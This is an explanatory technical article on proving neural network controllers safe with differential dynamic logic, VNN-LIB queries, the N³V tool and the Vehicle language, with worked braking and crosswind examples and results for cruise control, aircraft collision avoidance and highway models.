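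Here ctrl is a rule that many controllers satisfy, which the literature calls a control envelope. The plant may stop at any time up to $T$, so "after every possible run" includes every moment between two decisions. The proof therefore covers the time between samples and allows the control period to vary.

One proves the statement by finding a loop invariant, which plays the same role as a barrier certificate but must remain true under every action the envelope permits. For the toy car, $p>0$ is enough, because during one repetition the position moves in a straight line from $p$ towards $p+Tv$, and both endpoints are positive.

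A neural network $N$ can now replace the free choice of $v$ if it always chooses within the envelope:

$$p>0\;\rightarrow\;p+T\,N(p)>0\quad\text{for every } p.$$

This is a single-pass property. With $T=0.1$, the network $N(p)=-5p$ satisfies it because $p-0.5p$ is positive, while $N(p)=-20p$ violates it because it moves the car to $-p$.

### A braking condition with numbers

The argument for real braking is slightly longer. Let $d$ be the distance to a lead car that drives at constant speed, and $c$ the closing speed, which is positive while the ego car is catching up. The controller chooses an acceleration $a \ge -b$, where $b$ is the strongest braking available. Then $\dot d=-c$ and $\dot c=a$, and the requirement is $d>0$ forever.

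At full braking the ego car closes another $c^2/(2b)$ before the two speeds match. The natural invariant is therefore

$$d>\frac{c^2}{2b}.$$

If the controller chooses $a$ and the car keeps it for $T$ seconds, the invariant holds at the end of the period if

$$d-cT-\tfrac12aT^2>\frac{(c+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

Take $b=5$, $T=0.5$ and a closing speed of 10, so that the braking distance is 10 metres. The inequality then limits the acceleration as follows:

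| Distance (m) | Acceleration must be below (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 12 | −2.85 |
| 14 | −0.91 |
| 16 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 4.07 |

Checking only the end of the period is enough as long as the car is closing in throughout. The spare distance $d-c^2/(2b)$ changes at the rate $-c(1+a/b)$, which is never positive in that case, so the spare distance is smallest at the end.

It is not sufficient if the cars stop approaching partway through. Suppose they are 0.12 metres apart, closing at 1 metre per second, and the controller chooses $a=-4$. After half a second they are again 0.12 metres apart and separating at 1 metre per second, and the inequality holds because 0.12 is more than 0.1. But after a quarter of a second the ego car had moved 0.125 metres closer and hit the lead car. The condition therefore needs a second part:

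$$c\le0\quad\text{or}\quad c+aT\ge0\quad\text{or}\quad c^2<-2ad.$$

The three alternatives are that the cars were not approaching at the start, that they are not yet separating at the end, or that the chosen braking matches their speeds before contact.

When the invariant holds, full braking always satisfies both parts, so the controller always has a permitted action. If every action the controller takes satisfies both parts, the invariant stays true forever, by induction.

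If the network's output layer keeps the command within the car's limits, the search for a violation looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  x real [2])   ; distance, closing speed
  (declare-output a real [1]))

; the invariant holds
(assert (> (* 10.0 x[0]) (* x[1] x[1])))

; the command fails one part of the condition
(assert (or
  (<= (+ (* 10.0 x[0]) (* -5.0 x[1]) (* -1.25 a[0]))
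      (* (+ x[1] (* 0.5 a[0])) (+ x[1] (* 0.5 a[0]))))
  (and (> x[1] 0.0)
       (< (+ x[1] (* 0.5 a[0])) 0.0)
       (>= (* x[1] x[1]) (* -2.0 a[0] x[0])))))
```

The query has one copy of the network and no time step, yet an answer of "unsatisfiable" would prove safety for a trip of any length. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this query because of its arithmetic. The query squares an input, multiplies an input by the output, and combines the results with "and" and "or".

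### Extracting the condition and checking it

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this kind of argument into a general method. The user first proves the safety statement for a control envelope in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL, or takes a proof from the literature. A technique called ModelPlex then derives a formula specifying which new values the controller may set, given the old ones. The network verifier then searches for a state in which the invariant holds and the network's output violates this formula.

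If there is no such state, the original safety statement still holds when the network replaces the envelope, because the envelope permits every action the network takes. Every run of the new loop is therefore also a run of the old one, and the old proof covers it.

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed arrangement of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool, N³V, that breaks the query down for them:

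1. It surrounds each nonlinear expression with piecewise-linear bounds.
2. It divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap, with one linear query for each region.
3. An existing linear verifier returns every region that may contain a violation. Within such a region the network is a single linear function.
4. An exact solver checks the original nonlinear query on that region and discards it if the violation came only from the bounds.

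For ReLU networks, the answer is exact in both directions. The solver in the last step handles only the controller's few inputs, not the whole network.

### Cruise control and aircraft results

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues used the constant-speed model above with $T=0.1$ and $b=100$, and trained their own networks. The distance ranged from 0 to 100 and the relative speed from −200 to 200. The analyses took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and how closely the bounds followed the nonlinear expressions.

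A network with four layers of 64 units was unsafe. For about 3 percent of its inputs it chose an action outside the envelope, and some of these choices led to crashes. One such crash starts from a distance of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. The braking distance there is 3.1, but without braking the car closes 2.5 in the next tenth of a second, which leaves too little room to stop. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting some of the training runs inside the regions the tool had found. The retrained network was safe except at distances below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where a simple emergency brake could take over.

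They also tried the closed-loop tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP on the same network. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for a single control period on 0.009 percent of the states. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no verdict, while N³V covered the whole range in 124 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair to those tools, because they don't take an invariant as input, and a set that extends to the edge of safety leaves no room for over-approximation. On the ARCH-COMP benchmark, which starts with at least 26 metres to spare, the tools' successors needed only a few seconds.

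Two assumptions limit the cruise control result. The lead car never changes its speed, so the proof doesn't cover the ARCH-COMP scenario, in which it brakes. And the underlying theorem discards every run that leaves the chosen range of distances and speeds. A car that falls more than 100 behind and then returns too fast to stop is outside the proof. (If the units are metres and seconds, braking at 100 is also about ten times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can do.)

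The largest case was a vertical collision avoidance system related to VerticalCAS, whose networks have 270 ReLU units each. Here Teuber and colleagues reused a published dL proof. For an intruder in level flight, they checked one network for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict":

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time | Violating regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
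| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Six advisories to climb or descend | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

In one violation, the previous advisory was to climb, but the network's next advisory is to descend. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

Each new advisory determines which network runs next, so a run can pass from one of the two networks judged "safe" to an unsafe one. The two verdicts therefore do not show that any part of the system is safe by itself. They also leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found violations for these two networks too.

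### A lead car that may brake

Prebet and colleagues dropped the assumption of a constant speed. In their highway model, the other car may accelerate or brake at will within its physical limits. The invariant for an ego car driving behind compares the places where the two cars would stop:

$$x_e+\frac{v_e^2}{2b_e}+L\;<\;x_o+\frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of a car, $b_e$ is the guaranteed braking of the ego car, and $b_o$ is the hardest braking of the car in front. With both cars at 30 metres per second, and $b_e=5$ and $b_o=8$ metres per second squared, the ego car needs 90 metres to stop and the car in front needs 56.25. Their positions must therefore differ by at least 33.75 metres plus $L$, even if the ego car is already braking. If the ego car may hold its speed for 0.1 seconds before braking, it needs 3 metres more.

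The network in this study scores three actions (braking, keeping the speed and accelerating), and the car takes the one with the highest score. N³V (also called NCubeV) found almost 15,000 violating regions in 3.6 hours. Prebet and colleagues simulated the closed loop from a point in each region and saw 538 crashes when the front car drove as it had in training, and 3,593 when it braked hard.

They then trained a smaller network in simulations where the other cars often braked suddenly. It had no crashes in 1,000 random simulations with a braking front car, but verification found 11,059 violating regions, and simulations from these regions produced thousands of crashes. Random testing had missed many faults, as it did for the rarer aircraft encounters.

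In 221 of the simulated crashes, the ego car crashed even when it braked fully, which the dL proof rules out. The error came from the simulator, which computes motion with Euler steps. With a finer step, full braking prevented these crashes, but the network's own action still caused a crash in almost all of the 221 cases.

A worse mismatch concerned the "brake" action, which always slows the car in the written specification but lowers a target speed by 5 in the simulator's default settings. If a car is driving at 10 with a target of 20, braking changes the target to 15 and the car still speeds up. The condition from the proof is meaningless for a network trained with that action, so Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained their own network.

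A network that fails the condition can still be useful if the car checks each action against the formula while driving and replaces the ones that fail. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a braking car without this check, and in none with it. Like the proof, the check protects the car only while the model describes the road correctly.

### Vehicle: one statement for the verifier and the proof assistant

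In the work with dL, a person connects the system proof to the network query. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, makes that connection in software. The user writes the network property once, and Vehicle compiles it into queries for a network verifier. Vehicle then passes the proven property to Agda, a proof assistant in which the user proves the system property.

Vehicle's car example has nothing to do with cruise control. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind and must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. At each step the wind speed may change by up to 1, and the position sensor may be wrong by up to 0.25. The network reads the current and the previous sensor value, $s$ and $s_{prev}$, and returns a change $y$ in the sideways velocity. In Vehicle's notation the property looks roughly like this:

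```
@network
controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

safeInput x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

safeOutput x =
  -1.25 < controller x ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - (x ! 1) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The property says "for all", as an engineer would, and the compiler does the negation.

The number 1.25 comes from the system proof. In each step the position changes by the sideways velocity plus the wind speed. The sum of the two in the last step was therefore $p-p_{prev}$, where $p$ is the true position. If the wind stays the same, the next position is

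$$p+(p-p_{prev})+y=2p-p_{prev}+y.$$

The network receives $s$ and $s_{prev}$ instead, so this differs from $2s-s_{prev}+y$ by at most $3\times0.25=0.75$. The property keeps $2s-s_{prev}+y$ within 1.25 of zero, so the next position is within 2 metres of the centre before any change in the wind. That change adds at most 1 metre, which still leaves the car on the road. In Agda, the user extends this argument by induction to any number of steps.

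All of this is linear, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. Teuber and colleagues point out that Vehicle can import only linear properties in a standard form, so it could not import the braking condition above. The car's position is also defined only once per step, whereas the dL proofs cover all the time between steps. However, Agda can also be used to prove properties of the rest of a system, such as the software around the controller. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a comparable language.

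They also describe the embedding gap, a problem that affects both approaches. System properties are stated in metres and seconds, while a network's inputs and outputs are scaled numbers, so someone has to specify the conversion correctly, as with the TORA controllers.

### What the engineer has to supply

All the proofs for the highway model run in about three minutes total, and retraining the network does not invalidate them. Most of the effort is the human work of finding a model and an invariant that are both right.

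The ARCH-COMP car's acceleration follows the command with a lag that the simple braking model ignores. From a closing speed of 10 and a command of −5, the gap shrinks by 10 metres in the simple model but by about 14.4 with the lag. The invariant $d>c^2/(2b)$ would therefore allow states from which a crash is certain. A correct invariant has to depend on the ego car's current acceleration. The benchmark's network does not take that value as an input, so its command would have to be right for every acceleration the invariant allows.

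A safe controller can also fail the extracted condition because the condition, like the step condition of a certificate, applies even to states that the loop never visits. In the constant-speed braking model, the condition isn't too cautious about single actions, since it forbids an action only if keeping it for the whole period would make the car crash or leave it unable to stop in time.

In the crosswind example, a network can keep the car safe forever and still fail Vehicle's property. Suppose the network returns exactly $s_{prev}-2s$ when both readings are within 2.25 metres, and a useless output otherwise. If the car starts in the middle of the road with no wind, no sideways velocity and a correct sensor reading, then $2s-s_{prev}+y$ is always zero, the car never gets further than 1.75 metres from the centre, and no reading exceeds 2 metres. The network fails the property because of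 its outputs at readings that never occur.

A different invariant fixes the proof here. If the property covers only readings up to 2.25, but requires $2s-s_{prev}+y$ to stay within 0.25 instead of 1.25, the car stays within 2 metres of the centre and the readings stay within 2.25. The same network satisfies this version of the property. Finding it required re-examining the system proof, because the verifier's counterexample alone would not have revealed it.
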